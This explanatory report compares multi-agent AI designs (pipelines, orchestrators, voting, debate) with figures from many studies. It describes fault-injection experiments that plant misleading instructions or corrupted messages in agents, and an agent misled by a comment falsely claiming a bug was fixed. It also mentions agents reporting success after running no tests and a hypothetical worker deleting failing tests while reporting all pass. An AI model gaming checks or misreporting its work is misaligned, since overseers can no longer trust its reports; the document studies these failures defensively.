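Assuming that stages fail independently can also underestimate how often the pipeline succeeds, because several stages may fail on the same hard jobs. If all ten stages failed on the same 5% of jobs and no others, the pipeline would succeed 95% of the time, far more often than the formula predicts.

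A wrong specification does the most damage to these calculations, because later stages treat it as correct. Suppose the specification for refunds requires two decimal places in every currency. The Japanese yen has none in ordinary use, and the Kuwaiti dinar has three. The coder follows the specification, the tester writes tests that expect two decimal places, and the reviewer finds that the code matches the specification. No later gate catches the error, so d is zero for it. If one specification in ten contains a mistake like this, the pipeline can't succeed more than 90% of the time, however good the later gates are. The plan above therefore has an accountant check the specification against real refunds, which don't depend on what the agent wrote.

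### Which stages repair errors and which introduce them

Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, measured what happens to errors between stages. A planner proposed an answer, an executor answered after seeing the proposal, and a critic saw both answers and gave the final one. Barrak filled these roles with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in eight combinations, though the paper lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet in its description of the design and Claude Sonnet 4 in its results. The 673 multiple-choice questions came from PythonIO (programming), LogiQA (logic) and AGIEval (school and university entrance exams).

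Barrak knew the right answers, so a program could check the answer at each stage. It counted a repair when a stage corrected a wrong answer from the stage before, and a harm when a stage replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The table gives each as a share of all the questions a model handled in that role. Barrak presents the figures as totals for the whole study, but they match the counts for AGIEval alone.

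| Model | Repairs as executor | Harms as executor | Repairs as critic | Harms as critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.27% | 0.25% | 2.66% | 0.25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.01% | 0.25% | 3.04% | 1.90% |
| GPT-4o | 2.28% | 1.33% | 5.20% | 0.89% |

A stage can only repair the errors it receives, so these rates depend partly on the planner. As planner, GPT-4o got 40.49% of the AGIEval questions wrong, against 13.43% for Claude and 7.35% for Gemini. If each planner's error rate was the same in every combination, Claude as executor repaired about half of the errors it received, Gemini about one in seven and GPT-4o about one in twelve. Claude still ranks first, but GPT-4o rather than Gemini now looks like the weakest executor.

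The later stages repaired far more than the p^n formula allows. GPT-4o, as planner, gave a correct first answer about 60% of the time, and the formula would cap the whole pipeline at that accuracy. With Claude as executor and Gemini as critic, the pipeline reached 90.87%. Each stage also received the question and could answer it from scratch, so the stages were closer to repeated attempts at one task than to successive steps of a larger one. An agent that writes refund code from a faulty specification is less able to correct the error, unless it also receives the original request.

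Barrak compared this pipeline, which has defined roles and structured handoffs and which Barrak calls accountable, with a simple one in which each agent received only the question and the current answer. The accountable pipeline scored higher in 17 of 24 comparisons, lower in five and the same in two. The largest gain was on PythonIO, where three copies of Claude scored 61.42% in the simple pipeline and 97.64% in the accountable one.

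Much of that gain can't have come from the handoffs. Claude answered 53.54% of the PythonIO questions correctly alone but 96.06% as planner, even though the planner goes first and receives nothing from another agent. Something else must have changed, perhaps the prompt or the way the program read the answers. On LogiQA, where Claude did about as well alone as it did as planner, three copies of Claude gained nothing from the structured handoffs.

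Other results do suggest that the handoffs mattered. Gemini alone scored 99.21% on PythonIO, but two stages of Gemini followed by GPT-4o scored 71.65% in the simple pipeline, so GPT-4o must have replaced roughly a quarter of the right answers with wrong ones. The same combination scored 98.43% in the accountable version. A reviewer at the end of a pipeline can do harm, which is a reason to make it show an example of each fault before it sends the code back.

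Barrak recommends Gemini as planner, Claude as executor and GPT-4o as critic. This combination scored no better than Gemini, the strongest of the three, did alone. The scores were the same on AGIEval and PythonIO and slightly lower on LogiQA (83.75% against 84.45%). Accountable pipelines cost two to three times as much as the simple baselines and took up to ten times as long. Multiple-choice questions are much simpler than changing a product, and a company rarely has the right answers in advance, so it needs other methods to find the faulty stage in real work.

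### A predictable order and a predictable result

Jeremy McEntire, head of engineering at the holiday rental company Wander, reported a much worse result for a pipeline in his self-published preprint *The Organizational Physics of Multi-Agent AI* (Cage & Mirror Press, 2026). In Pulse 2.0's *Interview With Jeremy McEntire About The Organizational Physics Of Multi-Agent AI*, he says he gave four architectures the same model, a $50 budget and the job of building the server side of an application from seven small services. He fixed the scoring rules before the test.

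The single agent scored 28 out of 28. An orchestrator with workers scored 64%, and eight agents coordinating through shared files scored 32%. The pipeline scored zero. It had stages for diagnosing the problem, dividing the work, design, review, coding, testing and verification, with gates between them. According to CIO, there were eleven stages. McEntire had also added six mechanisms to prevent problems he expected, such as arguments over trivial details and repeated changes back and forth.

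In the interview, McEntire says that the pipeline spent $1.90 on five planning stages, never settled on a plan and wrote no code. But in *Your Agentic AI Is Recreating the Meetings It Was Supposed to Replace*, McEntire writes that it spent the whole $50 on planning and that the agents rejected 87% of submissions. The two amounts can't both be right for the same run, and they suggest different remedies. If the pipeline spent $50 on plans, a lower cap would limit the loss, but if it got stuck after $1.90, a person would need to settle the plan. If a gate rejected 87% of submissions at random, each piece of work would need nearly eight attempts on average to pass.

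McEntire also describes four code reviews that rejected work with 69 objections, none of which identified a verifiable error, and nine verification stages that reported success after running no tests. These examples probably come from two other pipeline studies he ran, since the pipeline in the comparison had no code to review. They show why the gate for the refunds tests has to count the tests as well as run them, since a program that checks only for failures will approve an empty set.

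The comparison is small, and accounts of its size differ. The biotechnology magazine GEN describes 28 separate programming tasks, and CIO describes 28 attempts. In the interview, McEntire describes a single project and a scoring scheme, so the 28 may be points for one piece of work. In that case, the pipeline's score of zero could reflect a single run that got stuck early. The result shows that a pipeline can fail completely, but it can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

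McEntire argues that such failures are structural and that better models won't remove them. He relies on the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory, which implies that a stage receiving only the previous stage's output can't recover information the previous stage discarded. The theorem doesn't apply to a stage that also receives the original request, as Barrak's agents did and as the coder and tester do in the plan for refunds. Passing on the request uses some extra tokens but gives later stages a chance to notice what the specification left out.

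A study from Stanford University supports a weaker version of McEntire's conclusion. According to The Decoder's *Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*, it compared single agents with five kinds of team, including sequential chains, on two reasoning tests. With equal computation, the single agent almost always did at least as well as the best team. Structured teams did better when the researchers heavily corrupted the input text, because dividing the work helped separate relevant information from noise. The study covered four models, the newest from 2025, and didn't test agents that use tools.

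McEntire has since built Pact, a pipeline based on executable tests, which agents write before the code. Its documentation reports results with Claude Opus 4.6 on five programming contest problems. A single attempt passed 167 of the 212 test cases for $0.60, five attempts passed 196 for $1.26, and Pact passed all 212 for about $13. McEntire is reporting on his own tool, and he doesn't report how a single agent would score if it also spent $13. Still, the results suggest that his earlier pipeline failed partly because of its gates, and not only because it divided the work into stages.

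An operator could have listed the stages of McEntire's failed pipeline in advance. The list would have been correct for the stages the run reached, but it wouldn't have shown that the run would never reach the coding stage. *What are you talking about* reports a similar problem in a shorter sequence, where a "Designer" agent makes a plan and a "Programmer" agent carries it out. Across twelve combinations of seven open models, the two agents' conversations didn't reliably produce correct or stable solutions.

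Caps make the cost of a pipeline more predictable. If each of ten stages may retry once, the agents run at most twenty times, and at least ten if the job finishes. With a token limit on each run, the company can calculate its maximum spending in advance. It can't calculate the success rate this way, because p and d depend on the models and the job. To estimate them, the company has to send the refunds change through the pipeline several times and check each result against real refunds that the agents haven't seen.

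## Adding a supervising layer

A pipeline needs a complete list of stages before the work starts, and the company may not have one. It counted eight parts of the product that handle money, but an agent that searches the code might find a ninth, such as gift vouchers. A fixed pipeline has no stage for vouchers, but an orchestrator can add the subtask and start a worker on it. The drawback is that a model then makes decisions that a programmer would otherwise have written down and tested.

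### How an orchestrator runs a job

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the lead agent that coordinates Claude's Research feature, which answers questions by searching the web and a user's documents. The lead agent first plans its approach and decides how many subagents to use. It saves this plan outside its context, because the system cuts the context off at 200,000 tokens and could lose the plan.

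Early versions of Anthropic's system often misjudged how far to divide a question, and sometimes started fifty subagents for a simple one. Anthropic therefore added rules to the lead agent's prompt. Finding a simple fact takes one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls, a comparison takes two to four subagents making 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research may take more than ten subagents.

The lead agent then writes a brief for each subagent, with an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of the subtask. When the lead agent wrote little more than "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent studied the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. In the currency change, the refunds worker's objective might be to pay each refund in the currency of the original payment. The lead agent would ask for changed code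 and test results, point the worker to the money module and the payment processor's documentation, and tell it not to change the payment page.

The subagents search at the same time, assess the results after each search, and return their findings to the lead agent, which decides whether it has enough information. If it doesn't, it can change the plan or start more subagents. This review mainly catches missing information. If a subagent misreads a company's accounts, its finding looks just like a correct one, and the lead agent may have no reason to check it.

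Once the lead agent has enough information, it combines the findings into a report, and a separate citation agent looks for the passage that supports each claim. That might expose a claim with no source, but Anthropic presents the step as a way to attribute claims and doesn't say how many errors it catches. Combining software is harder because a report can include two findings that disagree, while the refunds code and the payment page have to work together. The orchestrator therefore needs to merge the workers' code and run all the tests on the result.

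Mixture-of-Agents, a design from 2024, has layers but no orchestrator. Each agent in a layer receives the previous layer's answers and writes its own, and a final model merges the last layer's answers. No agent assigns subtasks or sends work back, so the design resembles a pipeline with several agents at each stage more than a supervised team.

### What the research system gained, and at what cost

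On Anthropic's internal research evaluation, Claude Opus 4 leading a group of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents scored 90.2% higher than Claude Opus 4 alone. One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided the companies among subagents and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

The 90.2% is a relative gain, and Anthropic doesn't give the two scores. If the evaluation has a maximum score, the single agent can't have reached more than about 53% of it, because a higher score multiplied by 1.902 would exceed the maximum. The evaluation was therefore hard for one agent, and it favoured questions that split easily into parts. The team's later gain with Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp was far smaller, though that is a different test.

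The team also used more computation. Anthropic found that a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about fifteen times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. On BrowseComp, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens to solve the problem. It doesn't report how a single agent would do with four times its usual number of tokens, so we can't tell how much of the 90.2% gain came from the orchestrator.

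The system became faster because the lead agent started three to five subagents at once instead of one after another, and each subagent used three or more tools at once. Together these changes cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%, although a single agent can also use several tools at once.

Anthropic warned in 2025 that most coding tasks had fewer parallel parts than research, and that agents were not yet good at delegating to each other in real time. Agents may have become better at delegating since then, but the currency change still has a chain of five subtasks that no orchestrator can shorten.

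### Whether supervision stops errors from spreading

Supervision should also catch mistakes before they reach the result. Kim and colleagues compared five architectures and gave each an "error amplification" factor: 1 for the single agent, 4.4 for the centralised design, which has an orchestrator, 5.1 for the hybrid design, 7.8 for debating agents and 17.2 for independent agents. They credit the orchestrator with intercepting errors before it combines the workers' results.

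It would be natural to read 17.2 as meaning that independent agents fail 17.2 times as often as one agent. An earlier version of the study even defined the factor as a ratio of failure probabilities. But it can't be one. Suppose a job has n subtasks, each fails with probability q, and one failure ruins the result. If the subtasks are independent, the job fails with probability

1 − (1 − q)^n ≤ nq

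The inequality holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. Dividing both sides by q shows that splitting the job among n agents can multiply the failure rate by at most n, so using three agents can at most triple it.

The single agent's failure rate sets an even lower limit. It failed 53.4% of the time on average, and no system can fail more than 100% of the time, so the ratio can't exceed 1/0.534, or 1.87. Kim and colleagues put the actual ratio of task failure rates at about 1.1 to 1.3. Ratios calculated from the average success rates they report are slightly lower, from 0.98 for debating agents to 1.18 for independent ones. The orchestrated team's ratio is 1.01, so it failed almost exactly as often as one agent.

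The larger factors come from an analysis of the tokens in the agents' traces. They presumably reflect how errors spread through the agents' working, much of which never affects the final answer. The study uses one factor per architecture for every benchmark and model, so the factor's effect is hard to separate from the other differences between architectures.

The factor also didn't predict performance well, and on its own it had no significant effect on success (p = 0.658). An earlier analysis of 180 configurations found that amplified errors did more damage in tasks with many tools (p = 0.007), but this result was no longer significant after Kim and colleagues added two more benchmarks (p = 0.332). A link with the single agent's success rate remained (p = 0.022), though it isn't significant after correcting for the nineteen coefficients tested.

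A separate count of error types gives a clearer picture of what an orchestrator can catch.

| Type of error | Single agent | Independent | Debating | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting itself or its premises | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Numbers more than 5% off after rounding or conversion | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Leaving out something already established | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
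| Misread messages or conflicting assignments | – | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% |

The orchestrator reduced omissions most, which fits its job of comparing the workers' results. Debating agents also made fewer errors than independent ones, so some of the benefit comes from having another agent look at the work, even if that agent isn't in charge. More supervision didn't always reduce errors. In the hybrid design, where workers also talked to each other, coordination errors rose to 12.4% and numerical errors to 26.4%.

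Across all designs in which agents communicated, Kim and colleagues found 22.7% fewer factual errors than with a single agent. This figure must be on a different scale from the factor of 4.4, which would mean more errors than with a single agent. The orchestrated team succeeded no more often than the single agent, so the errors it avoided either didn't decide the outcome or were offset by other problems, such as shorter turns.

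### What happens when one agent is faulty

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) planted errors in two ways in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. In one, a language model rewrote an agent's instructions so that the agent kept its role but made mistakes that were hard to notice. In the other, a program changed the agent's messages after the agent had written them, by default replacing a fifth of the lines in every message with wrong ones.

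They tested six systems, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, on programming, arithmetic with hidden traps, translation and judging pairs of answers. Only one agent was faulty at a time, and the others weren't told about it. The drops below are in points on a 0–100 scale.

| Structure | Systems | Faulty agent | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (a pipeline) | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | The coder | 23.7 |
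| Flat (agents talk back and forth) | Camel, SPP | The assistant or programmer | 10.5 |
| Hierarchical | MAD, AgentVerse | A debater or solver | 5.5 |

Huang and colleagues recommend hierarchical systems on this basis. They attribute the advantage to the agent at the top, which sees several answers to the same subtask and can choose the best one. In MAD, for example, two debaters answer the same question and a judge decides, so if one debater is faulty, the other still works. In MetaGPT, by contrast, only one agent writes the code. The comparison therefore varies both the supervision and the number of agents doing each subtask.

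Anthropic's lead agent gives each subagent a different subtask, and the orchestrator in the currency change would do the same. If the refunds worker is faulty, the orchestrator has no second version of the refunds code to compare with the first. In that respect the arrangement is more like MetaGPT than MAD, so we can't expect a drop of only 5.5 points.

The averages also have problems. Self-collaboration and SPP were only suitable for programming, where a faulty agent did the most damage (22.6 points, against 4.7 in translation), so including them may make the linear and flat structures look worse. The paper's conclusion gives different figures for the hierarchical systems, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods. If these are on the same scale, they average 10.7, no better than the flat systems.

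Huang and colleagues found that adding checks almost completely restored the performance of a pipeline with a faulty agent. The pipeline, Self-collaboration, has an analyst, a coder and a tester. It scored 76.2 on programming without faults and 43.3 with a faulty coder. When the researchers told every agent to challenge the work it received, and added an inspector that read and corrected every message, the score rose to 75.0, recovering 96.4% of the loss. The test was favourable because the inspector was never the faulty agent, but it suggests that pipelines are vulnerable less because of their shape than because no agent corrects mistakes. *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* (2026) likewise criticises earlier tests of linear workflows for often having no correction step after the fault.

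A later study reached the opposite ranking. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) damaged or dropped messages between agents. Flat systems still succeeded in 53.0% of the faulty runs, compared with 3.3% for sequential systems and 3.2% for hierarchical ones. The faults cut the only route by which the sequential and hierarchical systems passed later agents the evidence they needed, but the flat system had an extra, direct route.

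The two rankings are compatible if a system's protection comes from a second source for whatever the faulty agent or message should have provided. In the hierarchical systems that Huang and colleagues tested, that source was the other agents' answers, and in the flat systems in *When Messages Go Wrong*, it was the extra route. An orchestrator that depends on one worker's report has no second source unless it also runs tests on the code.

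The extra direct route mainly prevented failures that would have been noticed anyway. In the runs where failures could be classified as silent or noticed, flat systems failed 32.1% of the time, and about half of those failures were silent. Sequential and hierarchical systems failed about 95% of the time, but fewer than a fifth of their failures were silent. Silent failures therefore occurred in about 17% of runs for all three types of system.

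### Whether to strengthen the planner or the workers

Suppose an orchestrator produces a sound plan with probability a, each of n workers does its part correctly with probability b, and any fault ruins the result. If these are independent and nothing checks the work,

P(success) = a × b^n

If the planner is 95% reliable, each of ten workers is 99% reliable, and failures are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.95 × 0.99^10, or 0.86. Swapping the two reliabilities lowers it to 0.99 × 0.95^10, or 0.59. The workers' reliability is counted ten times and the planner's once, so a designer who can use a better model for only one role should give it to the workers.

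Checks can make the system more reliable. If a gate catches 80% of the workers' failures and allows one retry, each 95% worker becomes about 98.8% reliable, by the formula for a pipeline stage. The system with the 99% planner then succeeds 88% of the time. But gates on the workers can't catch a bad plan, just as later gates in a pipeline can't catch a wrong specification. With a 95% planner, the whole system can succeed at most 95% of the time unless something checks the plan.

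Kim and colleagues tested the two roles by mixing strong and weak models in their centralised team. The table shows success rates on BrowseComp-Plus.

| Strong and weak model | All strong | Only the orchestrator strong | Only the workers strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano | 34% | 19% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.7 | 43% | 37% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash | 37% | 18% | 23% |

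Strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better in all three model families, and Kim and colleagues conclude that the workers' capability matters more. The difference was only two to five percentage points on a hundred tasks from one benchmark, so it could be due to chance. The study's results for Claude are also inconsistent. In one chart, the all-Sonnet 4.5 team scores 32%, which would mean that the weaker orchestrator improved the result by ten points.

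There are also three workers to one orchestrator. Using the weak model instead of GPT-5 as the orchestrator lowered performance by 13 points, and using it as all three workers lowered performance by 15. For Gemini, the drops were 14 and 19 points. In those two families, the workers mattered slightly more as a group, but the orchestrator mattered more than any one worker.

For the currency change, an employee who knows the product could approve the list of subtasks before the workers start. Reading twenty lines takes a few minutes, and the employee may notice that gift vouchers are missing. Reading all the code from eight workers would take far longer, so programs should check as much of it as they can.

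### Waiting, dependence on one agent and lost detail

Anthropic's lead agent waited for every subagent in a batch to finish before it continued. This made the system simpler, but one slow subagent could hold up the whole job. If each of eight subagents has an independent 10% chance of running late, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^8, or 57%. The lead agent also couldn't redirect its subagents while they worked. Letting it continue as results arrive would save time, but it would then have to handle results based on different versions of the plan.

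The orchestrator's context is another bottleneck. Ten workers that each return 20,000 tokens would fill a 200,000-token context, leaving the orchestrator no room to reason about their reports. It can ask for shorter reports, but then it has less evidence to judge the work by.

If the orchestrator fails, the job may stop or, worse, continue with a bad plan. Anthropic saves regular checkpoints so that its system can resume after an error, but a checkpoint restores the orchestrator's plan without correcting it. Huang and colleagues found that faults in agents that give instructions did slightly more damage than faults in agents that follow them. MetaGPT scored 22.0 on programming with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty coder, and Camel showed a similar gap. Each gap is only seven or eight of the test's 164 problems, so this is weak evidence.

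Changing the orchestrator is risky for the same reason. Anthropic found that small changes to the lead agent could alter the subagents' behaviour unpredictably. It began by testing changes on about twenty typical questions. That is enough to notice a rise in success from 30% to 80%, but detecting a drop of five percentage points requires many more questions.

Summaries can also hide what workers did. The refunds worker might report that all tests pass without mentioning that it deleted two that failed. In a related example from Huang and colleagues, agents recognised a bug in some code but accepted the same code once a comment claimed the bug had been corrected. A similar comment could mislead all six systems. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and newer ones may be harder to mislead, but an orchestrator that reads only a worker's report has no other evidence of what the worker did.

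Anthropic suggests that subagents save their work to files and send the lead agent a short reference instead of a copy. This saves tokens and preserves the detail, though the detail is only useful if an agent or program opens the files. In the currency change, each worker could return the name of its branch and a list of the tests it added, changed or deleted. The code that merges the branch could then compare the list with the files and run the original tests, including the two that the refunds worker deleted.

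## Running rival agents and choosing among their results

The company can give the same subtask to several rival agents and compare their code, at several times the cost. In the currency change, the money module is the best subtask to treat this way because seventeen later subtasks depend on it.

This arrangement fails when every rival is wrong, or when at least one is right but the company picks a wrong result. Coverage is the probability that at least one rival is right, and selection is the probability of picking a right result when there is one. The arrangement's success rate is the product of the two.

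If each of n rivals is right with probability p, and they fail independently,

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If five rivals are each right 40% of the time, coverage, the chance that at least one is right, is 1 − 0.6^5, or 92%. A selector that finds a correct result 70% of the time when one exists succeeds 65% of the time overall. Picking at random succeeds 40% of the time, which is a selection rate of 43% (0.40/0.92), so a selector is useful only if its rate is higher than that.

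Rival agents that run the same model rarely fail independently. Suppose five such agents all give the same result on some tasks, whether right or wrong, and give independent results on the rest.

| Tasks on which all five give the same result | Coverage | Success with the 70% selector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Half | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| All | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In the last row the company pays for five agents and gets the success rate of one, and no selector can change that.

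### Ways to choose

A majority vote takes the most common answer, so a program must be able to tell when two answers match. This is easy with numbers or multiple-choice options. Three versions of the money module won't have identical code, but the company can run them on the same sums and keep the version whose results most often match the others'. The same method can settle a single small step or a whole task.

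A vote works better when the wrong answers differ from one another. On a yes-or-no question there is only one wrong answer, and a majority of the five independent rivals described earlier is right 32% of the time, which is worse than a single rival. If every wrong answer is different, two matching correct answers are enough to win, and the vote is right 71% of the time (with ties broken at random). In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove more generally that a vote among enough independent agents almost always finds the right answer if it is more common than any one wrong answer, even if fewer than half of the agents give it.

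A judging model can compare essays or designs, which a program can't match against each other. If there are too many results to compare at once, the judge can run a tournament and compare two at a time. A knockout among eight rivals takes seven comparisons, and the winner must win three of them. If only one rival is right and the judge has an 80% chance of preferring it in each comparison, it wins the tournament 51% of the time (0.8^3). Comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons, but a single wrong decision then matters less.

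The company can run an executable test on each rival's work and keep a version that passes. Suppose each rival has a 40% chance of writing the money module correctly, and the test accepts every correct version and a fifth of the faulty ones. A rival then passes with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.52, so a version that passes is correct 77% of the time (0.4/0.52). With five independent rivals, the company gets a correct module 75% of the time. Adding more rivals can't raise this above 77%, because they also supply more faulty versions that pass. With a better test, which accepts only one faulty version in twenty, five rivals would give the company a correct module 87% of the time.

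In a debate, the agents read one another's answers and revise their own, usually for two or three rounds, and then vote. In some systems, they vote on the written solutions. In *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), for example, each agent sees the solutions as a numbered list and replies only with the number of the one it prefers.

### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often each pair of models chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong. This is a different group from the one that compared five architectures.

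On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, which had 71 models and three wrong options per question, when two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random choices among the wrong options would match 33% of the time. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which had 349 models and usually nine wrong options, the rate was 42%, against 13% for random choices. Models from the same company chose the same wrong option more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

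Random choice is a low baseline for judging agreement between models, since a good question includes a tempting wrong option. Mistakes in the tests can also make models look more alike than they are. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines 160 questions that all 37 of its models missed, and describes agreement that came from a flaw in the test.

Shared mistakes affect judges too. Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. The judge overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked mistakes they shared with it as correct. It also underrated stronger models, because it marked their right answers as wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. A company that uses a cheap model to judge three versions from a better one could reject the best version.

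A standard formula converts correlation into a number of independent votes:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two voters. Eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are worth only 2.6 independent votes (*Model Capability Dominates*, 2026). More attempts can't raise this above 1/0.3, or 3.3. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models estimate quantities. The estimates of different models had a correlation of 0.591, so thirty estimates were worth 1.65 independent ones.

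The formula uses only the correlation between pairs, which doesn't determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of the questions, and any two are both wrong on a quarter. All three could be wrong together on a quarter of the questions, or on none. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested this with 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Chen estimated from the pairwise correlations that all 67 would fail on 2.1% of the problems in the mathematics test MATH-500. They all failed on 5.2%, though that is only 17 of 330 problems.

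### The gap between coverage and selection

Chen's results also show how much a perfect selector could gain over simply using the best model.

| Test | Models | Best single model | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 67 | 83.6% | 94.8% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 82.5% | 92.1% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science, multiple choice) | 52 | 84.6% | 100% |

Luck probably explains part of the 100% coverage, because when 52 models choose from a short list of options, at least one is likely to guess right. When Chen asked 79 of the science questions again without the options, there were ten that no model answered correctly. A lucky guess counts towards coverage, but a selector has no basis for choosing it over the wrong answers.

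*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice law questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so that option often won the vote.

Chen found the same problem in votes among three models, where two weaker models can outvote a stronger one. Across all 455 possible trios from a pool of fifteen models, the vote scored on average 10 percentage points below the trio's best member on a hard test and 2 points below on an easier mix.

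Combining different models helps when they are about equally good. Chen took six models of similar accuracy and compared votes among three of them with votes among three attempts by the best one. The mixed votes scored 2.7 points higher on average. Errors correlated at 0.42 between different models and at 0.80 between attempts by the same model. On MATH-500 the gain was 2.0 points, which could be due to chance. Chen's paper is a single-author preprint from a company, and the gain is small, but it appeared in all 60 ways of dividing the data.

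Using one model and varying the prompt is cheaper, but may not make the errors different enough. *Model Capability Dominates* tests this on competition mathematics, with one voter starting from small cases, for example, and another working backwards, and concludes that it doesn't work. Another option is to correct the vote for models that resemble each other. *Hidden Clones* (2026), which studies models that read images as well as text, gives one vote to each family of models rather than to each model. This helps when one family is much larger than the others, and when each family is right more often than not.

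### Debate against plain voting

Early support for debate came from its improvements over single agents. According to *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), Du and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helps most when the agents' first answers are diverse and wrong in different ways. More recently, in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), debates among three small models beat a single agent by 3.3 percentage points on school mathematics, 6.6 on general knowledge and 5.7 on common sense.

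Three agents that debate and each answer three times produce nine answers. When *Beyond Symmetric Agents* gave one model nine independent attempts and took a vote, debate lost its advantage on every test and scored 2.3 points lower than the vote on common sense.

Choi and colleagues compared three debate designs against a vote on the agents' first answers. Each group had five agents. The table gives average accuracy over seven tests.

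| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best debate design | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

The vote also needs much less computation, because it uses only the answers that the agents give before the debate starts. Longer debates didn't help. With Qwen, when every agent read every other agent's answers, accuracy fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five. Debate did better than the vote on some subjects, such as professional medicine, where it reached 81.6% with Qwen, against 79.4% for the vote.

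Choi and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why debate might add nothing. Suppose an agent puts a weight of p on the correct answer, and that its own evidence counts for as much as A answers from others. It then reads m answers, each correct with probability p. Its expected new weight on the correct answer is

(A × p + m × p) / (A + m) = p

Some debates move the agent towards the truth and others move it away, but the average change is zero. The agents in this model only count answers, but real agents also read arguments, so the theorem doesn't rule out that good arguments persuade them more often than bad ones.

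Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine published studies. In 123 comparisons, a multi-agent system had beaten a single answer, but 53 of those wins disappeared when the system was compared with repeated samples from one model. The other 70 remained, though the repeated samples often used less computation than the multi-agent system. Six of the nine studies were sceptical tests of whether such systems work, so these proportions may not be typical of the field.

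Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a debate among five copies of Llama 3.1 8B on 250 academic questions. The debate scored 56.7% and used about 19,600 tokens per question, while a vote over sixteen independent answers scored 58.1% and used about 14,000. The difference in scores is well within the margin of error, so the debate was roughly as accurate but used more tokens. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports a clearer disadvantage for debate when Qwen2.5-7B answered hard questions. Debate scored 60.7%, while agents that revised their own answers alone scored 66.7%.

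Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, reached a conclusion more favourable to multi-agent methods. They tested 34 configurations of voting, self-revision, debate and Mixture-of-Agents on two reasoning tests. As the compute budget grew, voting stopped improving first, while the multi-agent methods kept gaining, particularly on harder tasks. A company could therefore start with a vote and try debate only once extra votes no longer help. Most direct comparisons between debate and voting use small models, many from 2024, and models trained to work with other agents may debate better.

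Debate should help more when the agents know different things, because a vote can't combine their evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with five agents choosing among four candidates. All of them saw four facts that favoured the wrong candidate, and each also saw two of six additional facts that favoured the right one. A single agent with all ten facts was right 92.5% of the time. The debating agents were right 18.2% of the time, which was better than a vote among them but worse than random guessing. Every agent mentioned both of its additional facts in only 6% of cases, so the others usually couldn't use all the evidence.

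### When agents give up correct answers

Whether a round of debate helps depends on how many agents it corrects and how many it misleads. Let p be the share of agents with the right answer, b the chance that a wrong agent becomes right, and a the chance that a right agent becomes wrong. After one round, the share is

p × (1 − a) + (1 − p) × b

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that debate raises the share of agents that are right, p, only if p starts below b/(a + b), where a is the chance that a right agent gives up its answer and b is the chance that a wrong agent accepts a correction. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.3, the limit is 75%. A group that starts with 60% right rises to 66%, but one that starts with 90% right falls to 84% because it has so few wrong agents to correct. Debate can therefore lower accuracy even when agents are three times as likely to accept a correction as to give up a right answer.

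Agents sometimes give up right answers, even after reading the others' reasoning. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) isolated 487 cases in which an agent kept its answer after thinking again and after seeing the others' answers, but changed it after reading their full reasoning. In 30% of these cases the agent went from wrong to right, and in 34% from right to wrong. In the rest it switched from one wrong answer to another. In *SLMJury* (2026), where three small models debated as judges, the correct one gave way in 35–40% of the cases where they initially disagreed. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that telling agents they would earn a payoff for correct answers didn't significantly reduce how often they gave up right answers, and in many cases increased it.

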